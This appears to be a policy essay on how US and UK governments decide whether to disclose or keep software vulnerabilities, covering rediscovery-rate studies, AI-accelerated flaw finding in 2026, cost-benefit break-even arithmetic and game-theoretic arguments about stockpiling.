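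The complaint is stronger than the proposed remedy of adding outsiders to the board. A Microsoft employee on the board would eventually learn of a secret flaw in Windows and have to hide it from the colleagues who could fix it. They might also learn of weaknesses in a competitor's products. Someone from a consumer or privacy group would have no product to protect, but they would need a security clearance and could not tell anyone what they had seen. It would be simpler for GCHQ to give permanent seats to the departments responsible for health, business and energy, much as the American charter does for its ten members. That would not require showing flaws to anyone outside government.

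### Outside oversight and the two systems compared

Britain goes further than the United States in letting an outsider inspect the process. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the use of surveillance powers, began doing this at the request of GCHQ's director, at first without a statutory duty. SecurityWeek doubted in 2018 that this oversight would achieve much, because the law forbids the Commissioner to jeopardise an intelligence operation. The Commissioner's staff did, however, observe a board meeting the following year.

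Ministers put the arrangement into law on 8 December 2022 through the UK Government's *The Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Oversight Functions) Regulations 2022* (2022), which require the Commissioner to keep GCHQ's process under review, including through audits, inspections and investigations. The regulations don't require GCHQ to get the Commissioner's approval before it keeps a flaw, and they add no power to overturn a decision. They also don't set out the tiers or the criteria, so GCHQ could apparently change those without asking Parliament. The oversight was continuing in 2025, when IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) listed it among several duties the office had taken on without extra money.

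| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board from ten departments and agencies; disputes go to the National Security Council | GCHQ's panel and board; the NCSC's chief executive decides escalated cases and can refer exceptional ones higher |
| Default | Disclose, unless the government shows an overriding interest in using the flaw | Disclose, unless keeping the flaw has a clear and overriding national security benefit |
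| Deadlines | A few business days for most steps; none for disputes at the National Security Council | Tell the vendor as soon as practicable; apparently no fixed timetable |
| Review of retained flaws | Every year; talks reopen by the next business day if an agency finds someone else using the flaw | Within twelve months, or sooner on new evidence |
| Exemptions | A classified annex covers partner agreements and sensitive operations; staff can quickly disclose flaws from research or incident response | Flaws that the United States has shared; outsiders' reports to the NCSC, which it always discloses |
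| Outside oversight | An annual report that can go to Congress | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, with a statutory duty since December 2022 |

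## Estimating whether someone else will find the same flaw

Officials who want to keep a flaw have to guess whether somebody else will find it independently, which is called rediscovery. If nobody else ever finds the flaw in the office router, keeping it does very little harm to the router's owners unless it leaks. But if a criminal gang is likely to find it within a few months, keeping it exposes thousands of offices to a real risk so that an agency can read one ministry's mail.

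The estimated chance of rediscovery can nearly decide whether a flaw is disclosed. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials running a VEP in good faith would rarely vote to disclose any flaw from the NSA's stock. Trey Herr, then a researcher at Harvard, had a higher estimate and told CyberScoop that agencies should instead keep fewer flaws or examine them more aggressively.

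### "Nobody but us"

American officials call a flaw NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", if they think only their own side could exploit it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that takes "four acres of Cray computers in the basement" to use. He thought the NSA had no legal or ethical duty to get such a flaw patched, since hardly anyone else could exploit it.

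A flaw can be NOBUS even if other people know about it, as long as they can't exploit it. Under its criteria, GCHQ considers separately whether others could find a flaw and whether they could use it. A claim that a flaw is NOBUS usually rests on an advantage in computing power, rare skill or special access, and any of these advantages can disappear while the flaw is being stockpiled.

Hayden's example depends on an advantage in computing power, which shrinks as chips get cheaper and companies rent out machines that only governments used to own. A better method can also remove the advantage suddenly by reducing the computing needed to exploit the flaw.

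Rare skill has probably eroded fastest. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) describes Mayhem, a program that won a Pentagon contest in automated hacking. Mayhem found nearly 14,000 flaws in a popular version of Linux, 250 of them new, but it needed a dedicated team and a specialised supercomputer. Healey writes that AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable have now made that power available to everyone. Anthropic initially limited Mythos to selected partners, so this was not quite true at first. But *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US standards agency NIST and two universities, found that models anyone can download caught up within months at finding flaws and confirming them without human help. In March, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek had predicted that a large share of important flaw-finding would require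 little more than pointing an AI agent at source code and asking for zero-days (quoted by Willison in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*).

Special access means being able to reach a place that others can't. Much of the world's internet traffic crosses cables in the United States, Britain or their close allies, and a flaw that works only for someone tapping such a cable is useless to most criminals. The advantage ends if a rival taps such a cable or finds another way to reach the flaw. AI threatens it less directly, because reading code doesn't give anyone access to a cable.

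A large budget is a poor reason to call a flaw NOBUS ("nobody but us"). If an agency bought an exploit, the seller knows about the flaw too and may have other customers.

### A private stockpile from 2002 to 2016

For years officials had to rely mostly on judgement. Published estimates of the rediscovery rate ranged from about 1 to 9 percent, and most came from research on other questions. Two studies in 2017 tried to measure the rate properly.

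For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, got unusual access to data from a private group of exploit developers, whom they code-named BUSBY. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so its stock was a reasonable stand-in for an intelligence agency's. BUSBY gave them records of 207 exploits from a 14-year period but withheld another 20 to 30 as too sensitive.

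Three analysts then looked for evidence that anyone outside BUSBY had found and published the same flaws. They spent 30 to 45 minutes on each one, searching vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the wider web. If they found a match, they counted the flaw as dead from the date of publication. They usually didn't have permission to test an exploit against the latest version of the product, so they may have missed some dead flaws.

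About 40 percent of the exploits had died by the end of the period. Ablon and Bogart also considered an agency that threw out its dead exploits once a year. In the median year, outsiders had found and disclosed 5.76 percent of its stock. If the agency did this every 90 days instead, the median was 0.87 percent per period.

They estimated separately that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after BUSBY finds the flaw. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No feature of a flaw reliably predicted a long life, including the type of mistake, the operating system and whether the source code was public, but the sample may have been too small to show one, since only 127 exploits had complete enough dates for this analysis. The few exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, which is another reason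 to doubt that a purchased flaw is NOBUS.

The usually quoted figure of 5.7 percent a year is hard to reconcile with a mean life of 6.9 years. If a flaw's risk of dying were the same every year, a 5.7 percent risk would give a mean life of about 17 years, and a mean life of 6.9 years would require a risk of about 13.5 percent.

Using a median probably explains much of the gap, because a year in which many exploits died at once counts for no more than any other year above the middle. When Ablon and Bogart tried 30-day periods, the median was zero, even though outsiders found 40 percent of the stock. The two calculations may also cover different sets of exploits, since the lifespan calculation excluded those with missing dates. Even so, an official who wanted a yearly risk from this study would probably do better to start from 13 percent than from 6.

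### Duplicate reports to software makers

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public records instead. When two people report the same flaw to a vendor before it issues a patch, the vendor often marks one report as a duplicate. Herr and his co-authors gathered records from four projects and counted the serious flaws that at least two separate parties had reported. They narrowed an initial 4,209 flaws to 2,679, nearly all of high or critical severity.

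| Software | Flaws in sample | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android phones | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are corrected figures from October 2017. The first version, published that July, gave a range of 15 to 20 percent a year, as the security company Sophos's news site, Naked Security, reported at the time. Within days, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. The main problem was that the team had trusted Chrome's "duplicate" labels. Google's own testing software had generated many of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports from the same person. The team rechecked the Chrome duplicates by hand, and the rates for both browsers fell by about three percentage points.

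In the July version, Herr and colleagues had also combined their rate with an outside estimate of the NSA's stock and suggested that rediscovered government flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days caught in use each year. They removed this claim from the revision because no public research shows how government-held flaws differ from the rest.

Their records also miss many rediscoveries. The OpenSSL figure is especially doubtful, because the project's records credit only one of Heartbleed's two finders. If the most famous rediscovery is missing from the data, less famous ones probably are too. Some rediscoveries are also counted falsely, because people occasionally use several aliases to claim more than one reward for the same flaw.

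### Why the studies differ, and what both leave out

The two studies measured different kinds of overlap. Ablon and Bogart compared flaws that skilled attackers kept with flaws that the public later found. Those groups may use different methods and look in different places, which would keep the overlap low. Herr and his co-authors counted flaws that any two parties reported, and many of those parties were searching the same popular products for the same rewards.

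The datasets also differ in how long other people had to find each flaw. For BUSBY's flaws, this could be years. For those in the Harvard study, it was in effect the time between the first report and the patch, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that the vendor has already fixed. Some open-source projects issue a patch within a week, which leaves little time for a second report. So the 12.7 percent isn't strictly a yearly rate, and it would probably be higher if vendors took longer to issue patches.

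Neither study can count a find that stays secret. If a Russian or Chinese agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and quietly used it, Ablon and Bogart would have recorded the flaw as alive. An equities board should worry most about this case. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare their stockpile with an adversary's but couldn't get one, so they used public finds instead and called this a weak assumption.

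The Shadow Brokers leak revealed some of the flaws the NSA held. Herr and colleagues note that it included five serious ones and that somebody else had already found and used one of them. That would be a rediscovery rate of 20 percent, but five flaws are far too few for a reliable estimate, and nobody outside the NSA knows whether they were typical.

### From a yearly rate to the risk over several years

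Agencies often keep flaws for years, so a small yearly risk adds up. If r is the chance that somebody finds the flaw in a given year, the chance that nobody does is 1 − r. The flaw has to escape discovery every year to stay secret, so the chance that it lasts t years is (1 − r) multiplied by itself t times. The chance that someone finds it at some point in those years is everything else:

P = 1 − (1 − r)^t

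If the chance that someone else finds a flaw is 5.7 percent a year, for example, the chance that nobody else finds it within five years is 0.943^5, or about 75 percent, which leaves about a 25 percent chance that someone does.

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Chance of rediscovery within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND's median year | 25% |
| 12.7% | Harvard's corrected overall figure, treated as yearly | 49% |
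| 13.5% | Implied by RAND's mean life of 6.9 years | 52% |
| 15% | Low end of Harvard's first version | 56% |
| 50% | Hypothetical | 97% |

The estimated risk that someone else will find the same flaw within five years is about one in four using RAND's lower figure and about one in two using its higher one. An agency could use the lower figure in good faith and badly underestimate the risk.

The formula also assumes the risk is the same every year, which is unlikely. People tend to find the easy flaws early. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. A flaw that has lasted five years is therefore probably harder to find than average, and its risk for the next year may be lower than the figure in the table.

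That reassurance disappears if the people searching suddenly get better at finding flaws. Suppose a flaw has a 5.7 percent chance of being found in each of the first four years and a 50 percent chance in the fifth, because new tools have come out. The chance that somebody finds it within the five years is 1 − (0.943^4 × 0.5), or about 60 percent. An official reviewing the flaw at the start of the fifth year might wrongly take the four quiet years as evidence of safety.

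### Rediscovery since AI began searching code

Both studies cover a period when people did most of the searching, with help from fairly simple automated tools. AI models now search code on a large scale. This could raise the rediscovery rate, both because there are more searchers and because people who use similar models may find the same flaws.

In April 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a critical flaw in an online shop that let customers check out without paying. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the vendor replied that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. Someone who sorts such reports described a similar pattern in which one person finds a flaw with an AI tool and many nearly identical reports follow within days. A flaw in a shop's checkout is much easier to find than most of what an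 intelligence agency would want to keep, so the example is weak evidence about a typical NSA exploit. But Anand also asked how many others had found the flaw and kept quiet, given that ten honest people had found it, and that question applies to harder flaws too.

A case from the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, is closer to an agency's concerns. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim found a serious flaw called Dirty Frag and agreed with Linux distributors to keep it quiet for five days while they prepared patches. Other people published the same class of flaw within hours, before any distributor was ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. But Kim and the others may not have been searching entirely independently. Another serious kernel flaw had come out about a week earlier, and *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) describes a series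 of similar ones within a few weeks, so many researchers were probably already looking in the same area.

Open-source maintainers are receiving reports of the same flaw from different people. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaws within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Clemens Lang of Red Hat described the same thing in a message archived by Openwall and said the groups were using AI. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in the same discussion that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once.

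Bagnall's estimate can be compared with the Harvard figure of 12.7 percent because both are the share of flaws reported more than once. It would be a large increase, but it is one developer's impression of one project. Someone else in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) had seen little evidence of duplicates. They had reported about a dozen flaws to a major project, and nobody had called any of them a repeat.

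AI can also help someone find a flaw from only a hint. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, shared a security fix for discussion before its release. About ten minutes later, suspicious requests reached his website, according to *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026). Madhavapeddy then found that AI agents could locate the flaw when told only roughly what it was about, according to a passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026).

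The agents had a clue, so this isn't rediscovery in the strict sense. It still matters for equities decisions, because the American board can warn some users instead of telling the vendor. A warning to avoid one feature of a particular router might now be enough for an attacker with an AI agent to find the flaw.

### How easily cheap models find known flaws again

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest thing to a controlled test of rediscovery. They work for AISLE, a company whose AI scanner has found hundreds of flaws in open-source software. They took 95 of those flaws and asked ten small, inexpensive models to find them again, without any description, in versions of the software that still contained them. A finding counted only if it identified the same piece of code, with the same cause and consequences.

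The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws over four attempts. Combining models worked better, with three cheap ones finding 70 for a total of $66. Repeating the search also helped. A single attempt missed about a third of the flaws that the same model found in four, so a searcher who misses a flaw once may find it by trying again.

The test made the task easier in two ways. Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to examine, which helps a lot in a large program. The set also included only flaws that AI had already found, so it left out any that AI can't find. On the other hand, they didn't use the strongest models to search. The results show that cheap tools can find many of these flaws again when they are looking in the right place, but not how likely a flaw is to be found again in a given year.

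### Flaws that remain hard to find

When the models had a short briefing about the software, they together found all but 11 of the 95 flaws in the test. Nine of those 11 were in programs written in C, an older language that OpenSSL and much other basic internet software use. The typical model found 81 percent of the flaws in JavaScript but only 31 percent of those in C. An agency holding a subtle flaw in a C library could still reasonably argue that most people wouldn't find it soon, though a rival government would use better models and spend much more than $66.

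People who find flaws for offensive use also expect some to keep their value. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), written for the security firm Margin Research, proposes the term "half-day" for a zero-day in software that AI models already search heavily, which a buyer should assume won't last as long. By implication, a flaw in a product that few models examine is still an ordinary zero-day. The firm works in offensive security and has an interest in saying that such flaws are still worth buying, but the distinction is sensible because the most popular products attract the most searching.

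That pattern gives an equities board more reason to disclose flaws in widely used software, where the decision is hardest, because other searchers are now most likely to find those flaws. Flaws in obscure products will probably stay secret longer, but decisions about them were often easier already.

Flaws in industrial control systems might stay hidden longer than flaws in a browser. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from IAPS, notes that the big makers of these systems seemed to be missing from Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos. But the systems run power stations and waterworks, so the damage could still be large if an estimate that rediscovery is unlikely turns out to be wrong.

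### The missing number for 2026

Nobody seems to have published a new yearly rediscovery rate. In their November 2026 review of the evidence, Lbath and colleagues still gave RAND's estimate of 5.7 percent for privately held zero-days, based on data that ended in 2016.

The number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, and reports of severe flaws that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code rose severalfold. The rise in reports of old flaws is particularly bad for anyone relying on exploits like the long-lived ones RAND studied, because flaws that had long escaped notice now seem to be surfacing.

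As a rough estimate, if the rate at which others find a secret flaw doubled along with the number of disclosures, RAND's 5.7 percent would become about 11 percent a year, and the five-year risk would rise from 25 to 44 percent. Starting from the 13.5 percent implied by RAND's mean life, the yearly risk would become about 25 percent and the five-year risk about 76 percent. These figures could be too high if most of the newly disclosed flaws are in software that agencies don't care about, and too low for old flaws in popular code, where reports have far more than doubled.

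An agency could better estimate whether others will find a particular flaw by running several publicly available models on the affected product, without hints, and seeing whether they find it. If a cheap model finds the flaw in an afternoon, the claim that nobody else could is very hard to defend. If every model misses it, that supports keeping the flaw secret, but less strongly than a find supports disclosure, because another attempt or a model released next month might succeed. The agency would have to repeat the test as new models come out, and a yearly review may be too slow.

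## Weighing intelligence value against the risk to everyone else

The chance that someone else will find a flaw is one of many things the American board has to consider. Annex B of the charter lists about two dozen questions, roughly two thirds of them about defence. Most of the rest are about intelligence and law enforcement, with one about business and one about foreign relations. In a post for the White House, Rob Joyce wrote that the list would help standardise how officials weigh each case. Like the British criteria, though, the questions are unweighted, and some are much easier to answer than others.

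### The defensive questions

Officials need to know how widely the product is used and how many versions of it contain the flaw. For the office router in the earlier examples, sales records and internet scans would give a reasonable count. Officials also use the history of similar products to judge whether attackers would bother with the flaw if they knew about it. A router would be an attractive target. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that security appliances and "edge" devices, which connect a private network to the internet, accounted for 14 percent of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2026.

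The risk also depends on what access an attacker needs. A flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit is far more dangerous than one that requires a password or a visit to the building. It is worse still if it can do harm without a second flaw. The agency's engineers usually know these details better than anyone because they have built and tested the exploit.

An agency that buys an exploit may not understand the flaw well enough to judge its risk. The Century Foundation (2017), an American think tank, says the FBI refused to disclose how it had unlocked the San Bernardino gunman's iPhone. It later emerged that the bureau had bought the exploit from a company and didn't know how it worked. An agency in that position can't tell whether changing settings would block the attack, or how hard it would be for someone else to find the flaw.

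A flaw's severity depends partly on who owns the product. The same router flaw might expose a dentist's appointment book or a law firm's files, and nobody has a full list of owners. Departments on the board can identify some of them. The Department of Energy, for example, could find out whether power companies use the router, though asking too many of them might reveal that it has a flaw.

Officials also ask whether ordinary good security practice would already stop an attack, and whether the government or other defenders could detect one. If nobody can detect an attack, a lack of reports is little evidence that none has happened.

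### Intelligence, business and foreign relations

To judge a flaw's intelligence value, officials ask what it has produced so far and what it might produce later. The agency can count the reports that came from the flaw and find out who used them. Assigning credit is harder when a report also drew on an intercepted call or a human source. The agency that wants to keep the flaw also makes the forecast of its future value.

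Officials also ask whether a flaw has special value against hackers, military targets or the subjects on the government's ranked list of intelligence priorities, and whether exploiting it could protect soldiers or civilians. The Century Foundation, which wants the process reformed, accepts that zero-days matter most in high-stakes operations. The targets of these operations have hardened their defences, and a zero-day is sometimes the only way in.

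The agency may have another way to get the same intelligence, and AI could make such alternatives more common. AI is sharply cutting the cost, time and skill needed to find zero-days, according to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a 'zero-day.' The spyware industry is watching*. NSO Group, a spyware company, reportedly kept several exploits and cycled through them as vendors issued patches. If an intelligence agency did the same, losing one flaw would interrupt an operation without ending it. But switching helps the public only if the replacement is safer. If the NSA gives up a flaw in one popular router and starts using a flaw in another, it only moves the risk to the second router's owners.

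Disclosure can also expose past operations. Once a patch is out, technicians at a foreign ministry the NSA spied on can search old records for signs that someone used the flaw, and they may work out what the agency took.

The business question is how the government's relations with industry would change if companies learned that it had known of the flaw. The answer depends heavily on what the government did with the knowledge. In January 2020 the NSA announced that it had reported a critical flaw in Windows 10 to Microsoft, and it won praise for doing so (Loomis and Scott, 2021, *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains*). Microsoft would presumably have reacted differently if it had learned from a leak that the NSA had kept the flaw for years.

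Melissa Hathaway, a former cyber policy adviser, said in an interview quoted by the Century Foundation that officials "never actually, really, thought about the economic consequences" of not sharing flaws. That was before the charter, whose defensive questions cover harm to American businesses. Its foreign relations question requires officials to consider how another country would react to learning what the United States knew, but not how much harm the flaw could do there.

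### Why disclosure can also do harm

Because a patch shows attackers where to look for the flaw, Annex B requires officials to estimate how soon owners would install the patch and how many machines would still lack it after a year. They must also judge whether enough American owners would install it to offset the help it gives attackers.

Attackers exploit flaws much faster than system owners fix them. In 2026 attackers took an average of 24 hours to exploit a flaw, down from 72 hours in 2025, a Recorded Future adviser said in The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026 as it did* (2026). The median time to fix a flaw that attackers were known to be using rose from 32 days to 43, according to Verizon figures in SecurityWeek. Companies fully fixed only 26 percent of such flaws in 2025, according to Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*.

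Those figures describe flaws that attackers chose to use, and attackers ignore nearly all the others. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports on a study by Google's threat researchers of disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. New disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23 percent of that year's flaws.

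Even that overstates how often disclosure leads to an attack, because it includes flaws that attackers were using before the vendor knew about them. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, of which about 88, or 11 a month, were zero-days. Attackers therefore began exploiting about 53 flaws after disclosure, out of some 61,000, or fewer than one in a thousand.

The flaws that reach an equities board are much worse than average, though. Google rated about 3 percent of the year's flaws as high risk, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). That would be roughly 1,800 flaws, of which attackers exploited 75, or about one in 25. Disclosure itself probably adds less risk than that, because some of the 75 were probably zero-days and Google may rate a flaw higher when attackers are already using it.

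Attackers can be very quick to exploit a flaw they want. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven days. The intruders stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners.

This kind of attack seems to be growing. Subtracting zero-days from Google's monthly totals leaves between two and three exploited flaws a month in 2025 and about seven in 2026. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements. But The Business Times reported that the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no increase as of late July, so the trend may depend on which count is used.

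Neither count can include attacks that nobody notices. Steve Povolny of Exabeam, a security company, told ITPro that states and exploit brokers might be finding many zero-days with AI and using them quietly. He thought it more likely that AI wasn't yet good enough to find important ones, but recent discoveries cast doubt on that. For example, AI helped find severe flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70 percent of websites.

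### A break-even calculation

Suppose a flaw brings in intelligence worth $2 million a month. If a hostile group found the flaw and used it, the attacks would cost $300 million that disclosure would have averted. Let p be the chance that a hostile group finds it in a given month. Keeping the flaw for another month is worthwhile if the intelligence is worth more than the expected loss:

2 > 300 × p

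The two sides are equal when p is 2/300, or about 0.67 percent a month. The chance over a year is then 1 − (1 − 2/300)^12, or about 7.7 percent. The board can decide month by month because it can always disclose later.

At RAND's lower estimate of rediscovery, 5.7 percent a year, the monthly chance is 0.49 percent and the expected loss is about $1.5 million a month. That is less than the intelligence is worth, so the board would keep the flaw secret. At 15 percent a year, the expected loss is about $4 million a month, and the board would disclose the flaw. It would also disclose at 13.5 percent, the higher figure implied by RAND's data, so two officials could take different numbers from the same study and reach opposite decisions.

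The result is just as sensitive to the other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Break-even chance per year | Decision at 5.7% | Decision at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.7% | Keep | Disclose |
| The agency could get half the intelligence another way | 3.9% | Disclose | Disclose |
| Many owners don't patch, so disclosure averts only $180 million | 12.5% | Keep | Disclose |
| The board also counts $200 million in losses abroad | 4.7% | Disclose | Disclose |
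| Warnings already protect many users, so only $100 million is at stake | 21.5% | Keep | Keep |

The $300 million figure also holds only if closing this flaw would stop the attacks. If the hostile group has a dozen other ways into the router, it will use one of those, and disclosure will avert much less.

### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody can reliably put a dollar value on much of the intelligence a flaw provides or the harm it allows. Access to a foreign ministry might produce nothing for a year and then a single message about a planned attack. An intruder exploiting the same flaw might delay surgery at a hospital or help a repressive government identify a journalist's sources. Averaging these outcomes in dollars obscures how different they are.

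Officials can still use the calculation in reverse, to find how much the intelligence would have to be worth to justify keeping the flaw. At 15 percent a year, that is about $4 million a month. Officials who can't put an exact value on the intelligence may be able to agree that it is worth less than that. Having a threshold also makes it harder for an agency to win the argument just by calling its access valuable.

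Harm abroad is a bigger omission. Under the charter, officials are to consider government systems and American businesses and consumers when they ask whether enough people would install a patch. If the router were popular in Brazil and rare in the United States, Brazilians could bear nearly all of the $300 million loss, and the board could follow its questions faithfully and still give that loss very little weight.

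The United States has a selfish reason to count foreign losses too. The Century Foundation points out that malicious software is hard to control and can infect machines that nobody meant to attack. An outbreak that starts in Brazil could easily reach an American company's offices there and then its network at home.

### Options between disclosing and keeping

The charter also lets the board advise certain owners without describing the flaw, a middle option between telling the vendor and telling nobody. For instance, the board could tell hospitals and power companies to turn off the router's remote-management page. If those owners would have suffered $200 million of the $300 million loss, and they all complied, the break-even chance would rise to 21.5 percent a year, as in the table's last row. The board could then justify keeping a flaw that it would otherwise disclose. But a board that overestimates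 how many owners follow such advice will keep flaws for too long. The advice may also leak, and AI agents can now find some flaws from a very small hint.

The board could also limit how the government uses the flaw. For example, it might allow the NSA to use it against one ministry for six months. Each attack gives the target a chance to record the exploit and work out the flaw, so limiting attacks reduces that risk. However, it doesn't stop somebody from finding the flaw independently in the router's code.

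Another choice is to give American and allied government bodies a classified warning. They could protect their own networks, and an ally would have less reason to feel betrayed if the secret came out later. But most private owners of affected systems would stay exposed, and every additional person who knows about the flaw could leak it.

Finally, the government can tip off the vendor indirectly, for example through a researcher with no visible link to the NSA. Everyone who installs the patch is then protected from the flaw, but the NSA loses its access just as it would with an open report. An indirect tip therefore makes sense mainly when the government worries about revealing its sources or methods. Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, might also serve this purpose. It sends reports to vendors through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's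 *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, and one more flaw among thousands might not attract attention.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the owners of the government's most sensitive systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Leading AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods two days earlier, but a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery.

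The government has not named the companies or the affected encryption. The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other offices said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten* reported. Both statements could be true if, for example, the attack works only against certain systems or needs a lot of computing power.

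The warning looks much like the charter's option of giving advice without naming the flaw. The NSA told system owners to list the encryption they depend on, plan to replace hardware where necessary and make sure their systems can switch to new algorithms, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Attackers can learn very little from such broad advice, but it also gives owners little idea of what to fix first.

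Officials have not said whether the discoveries went through the VEP, and it may not have applied. The charter exempts a flaw once the vendor knows about it, but an encryption method that thousands of products share has no single vendor. The AI companies could also tell other people, so the government may not fully control whether the discoveries stay secret. The charter instructs officials to encourage outside finders to disclose their discoveries where appropriate, which would fit this case. But a way to break widely used encryption would be extremely valuable to the NSA, which would have a strong reason to ask for a delay.

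The break-even calculation changes when the flaw is a weakness in encryption, because better encryption protects new messages but not those already stored. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so disclosing the weakness would avert less harm than disclosing the router flaw. A spy agency would also lose less intelligence, since it could still read whatever it had recorded.

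### How many flaws governments should keep

Schneier argued in *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA* that defence is more important than offence and that governments should patch almost every flaw they find. He cites the President's Review Group, which wanted the government to ensure that zero-days were generally "quickly blocked" but allowed temporary exceptions.

Schneier's main example is Hacking Team, a company that sold spyware to repressive governments. In July 2015 intruders stole and published its files, revealing the flaws its products used. Schneier assumes that the NSA had already broken into the company and could have crippled those products by reporting the flaws. There is no public evidence of an NSA break-in, so the example doesn't show that the agency made a bad choice. But the argument for disclosure is especially strong when an agency learns of a flaw from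 somebody else's attack tool, because the agency no longer has to guess whether a hostile user will find the flaw.

Schneier acknowledged that this would have drawbacks. If exploit sellers saw their flaws patched soon after offering them for sale, they would suspect spying and improve their security. Prices would also rise for the United States, one of the biggest buyers.

Joyce wanted to keep a select few flaws, largely for use against very capable hackers whose activities might otherwise go unnoticed. Breaking into their systems can show who carried out an attack and provide evidence of crimes. Ian Levy defended a similar approach for GCHQ. On this view, a secret flaw can protect the public as well as endanger it, and the break-even calculation can account for that protection by using a higher intelligence value. Joyce also denied that the government had "massive stockpiles", but gave no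 number.

Aitel and Tait (2016), in *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong*, rejected the process itself. Both had worked for intelligence agencies before founding security consultancies. They called the VEP "broken" and described it as thin public relations cover. According to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016), their main complaint was that it put the United States at a disadvantage to its adversaries. They thought reformers would make matters worse by insisting on disclosure after a short time and a separate review of every flaw.

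Part of Aitel's argument is hard to dismiss. A foreign agency that never discloses flaws doesn't lose access through a commerce ministry's vote to disclose them. But Aitel also claimed that other people would "almost never" get hold of the exploits the government buys. Common Dreams (2016) published a reply noting that the NSA had bought from Vupen, a French dealer that could sell the same exploits to other customers unless it had promised exclusivity. RAND later found that bought exploits were short-lived, which supports the reply.

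Another critique, Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs*, objected that Aitel and Tait judged the process only by its effect on intelligence work, when it exists to weigh other interests as well. That objection seems right, because showing that disclosure harms the NSA's work doesn't show that the harm outweighs those other interests.

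### When two countries face the same choice

Whether Joyce's comparison of total disclosure to disarmament holds depends on what rivals do. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, a 2010 paper by Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, presents two models of this problem using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. Countries in the models can tell vendors about the flaws they know of and protect themselves, or seek an offensive advantage and remain at risk.

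A simpler game shows why keeping flaws is tempting. Two countries use the same software, and each finds one flaw that the other has missed. A country that keeps its flaw gains 10 points from spying, and the other country loses 40. If both keep their flaws, each ends at −30, whereas each would end at zero if both disclosed.

But if its rival keeps a flaw, a country ends at −40 by disclosing its own and at −30 by keeping it. If the rival discloses, the country ends at 0 by disclosing and at +10 by keeping. Each country is therefore 10 points better off keeping its flaw whatever the other does, but when both keep their flaws, both end up worse off than if they had both disclosed.

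The result changes if keeping a flaw also endangers the country's own public. Suppose criminals might find it too, and the expected damage at home is 12 points. A country that keeps the flaw gains 10 points but loses 12, so each country should disclose even if its rival doesn't. If AI makes criminals more likely to find the same flaws, countries could have a reason to disclose more even without an agreement.

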